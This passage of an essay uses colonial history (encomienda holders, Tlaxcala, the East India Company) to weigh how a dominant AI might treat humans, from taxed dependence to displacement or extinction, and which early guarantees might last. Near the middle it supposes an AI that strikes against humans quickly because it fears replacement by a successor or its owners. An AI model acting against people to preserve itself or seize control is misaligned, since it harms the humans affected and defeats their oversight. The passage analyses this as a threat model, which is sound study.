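Survival fits the pattern much less well. Spain wanted workers in both Peru and Mexico, so it had a strong interest in keeping people alive. Both populations collapsed anyway, mostly from disease, and the Spaniards did not know how to prevent the deaths.

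A superintelligent AI would know far more medicine than a Spanish viceroy did, so it could probably keep human workers healthy if it wanted them. The epidemics are therefore a weak objection to applying Thompson's model to AI, though they are a better objection to citing colonial Peru as proof that rulers look after the workers they need.

Disease doesn't explain everything. Spanish officials blamed the holders of encomiendas, whose grants were insecure, for taking too much tribute. If a holder valued tribute next year at 0.9 times the same tribute this year, but had a 30% chance each year of losing the grant, his effective discount factor would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is just below the threshold of 0.67 in the first example, so he would do better to take everything at once. The East India Company's employees, who meant to make their money and go home, had a similar outlook.

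The same could happen with AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI may act against humans quickly, even if its plan might fail, when it knows a new version will soon replace it. Thompson is probably right that an AI secure in its position would be patient. But an AI that feared its successor, its rivals or its owners might be impatient, more like an encomienda holder than a king.

A ruler's aims predict fairly well which peoples kept their land, but they predict poorly how many people survived. The comparison also covers few cases, which differ in more than the rulers' aims. Spain ruled the main labour-seeking cases and English-speaking settlers dominated the land-seeking ones, so some of the difference in outcomes may come from their laws, their religion or the number of colonists.

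If humans lose control while AI still needs their work, taxed dependence is a reasonable forecast. Once machines can replace human workers, displacement becomes more likely, and extinction becomes possible if the AI's use of land and energy leaves too little for people. Shared rule and protected minority status would then depend on the AI's values or on a guarantee that people had arranged beforehand.

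### Which early guarantees lasted

Weaker peoples obtained many promises while they were still strong or useful. The promises fared very differently once they no longer were.

| Guarantee | How long it lasted | What kept it going |
|---|---|---|
| Christian offices in Lebanon | Since 1943, with changes | Christians could still resist |
| Tlaxcala's place directly under the Crown | Nearly three centuries | The Crown wanted allies and a check on settlers |
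| Communal land in Peru's mining districts | Until soon after the mita ended | The state needed conscripts |
| Spain's treaty with Vilcabamba | Six years | The Inca state was hard to conquer |
| The East India Company's payments to the Mughal emperor | Less than ten years | Very little, since the Company had already beaten the emperor's army |
| Written treaty rights in the United States and New Zealand | Often ignored for a century, then partly enforced | Courts that the government obeyed |

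Promises of regular payment were among the weakest, because the stronger side could save money by stopping. This is a bad sign for plans that rely on a dominant AI paying humans an income indefinitely. Promises that the stronger side found useful lasted much longer, but they usually ended once they were no longer useful to it.

Vetoes and reserved seats lasted when the group holding them could still cause trouble, or when these protections were too weak to matter. Turkish Cypriots had powerful vetoes but lost their part in the government within four years. Māori had four seats in parliament for well over a century and could rarely stop anything the majority wanted.

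Written rights were the only kind that regained much of their value after the weaker side had lost its strength. For an agreement with AI to recover in this way, it would need surviving claimants, independent courts and a stronger side that had come to care about old promises, as in New Zealand. The critic on the forum gives a reason to doubt the last two. Human courts work partly because most judges and police officers want to follow the rules, even when they could get away with breaking them. A world run by AI systems that obeyed rules only out of self-interest would need laws that relied much less on trust, with some way to restrain the enforcers as well.

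Salib and Goldstein suggest that people move first by granting AI rights before it becomes dangerous. People would give something up by granting rights to an AI they could still exploit, so doing so would be a believable sign that they meant to cooperate. Tlaxcala did something similar when it sheltered the defeated Spaniards in 1520. It won lasting privileges but never recovered its independence.
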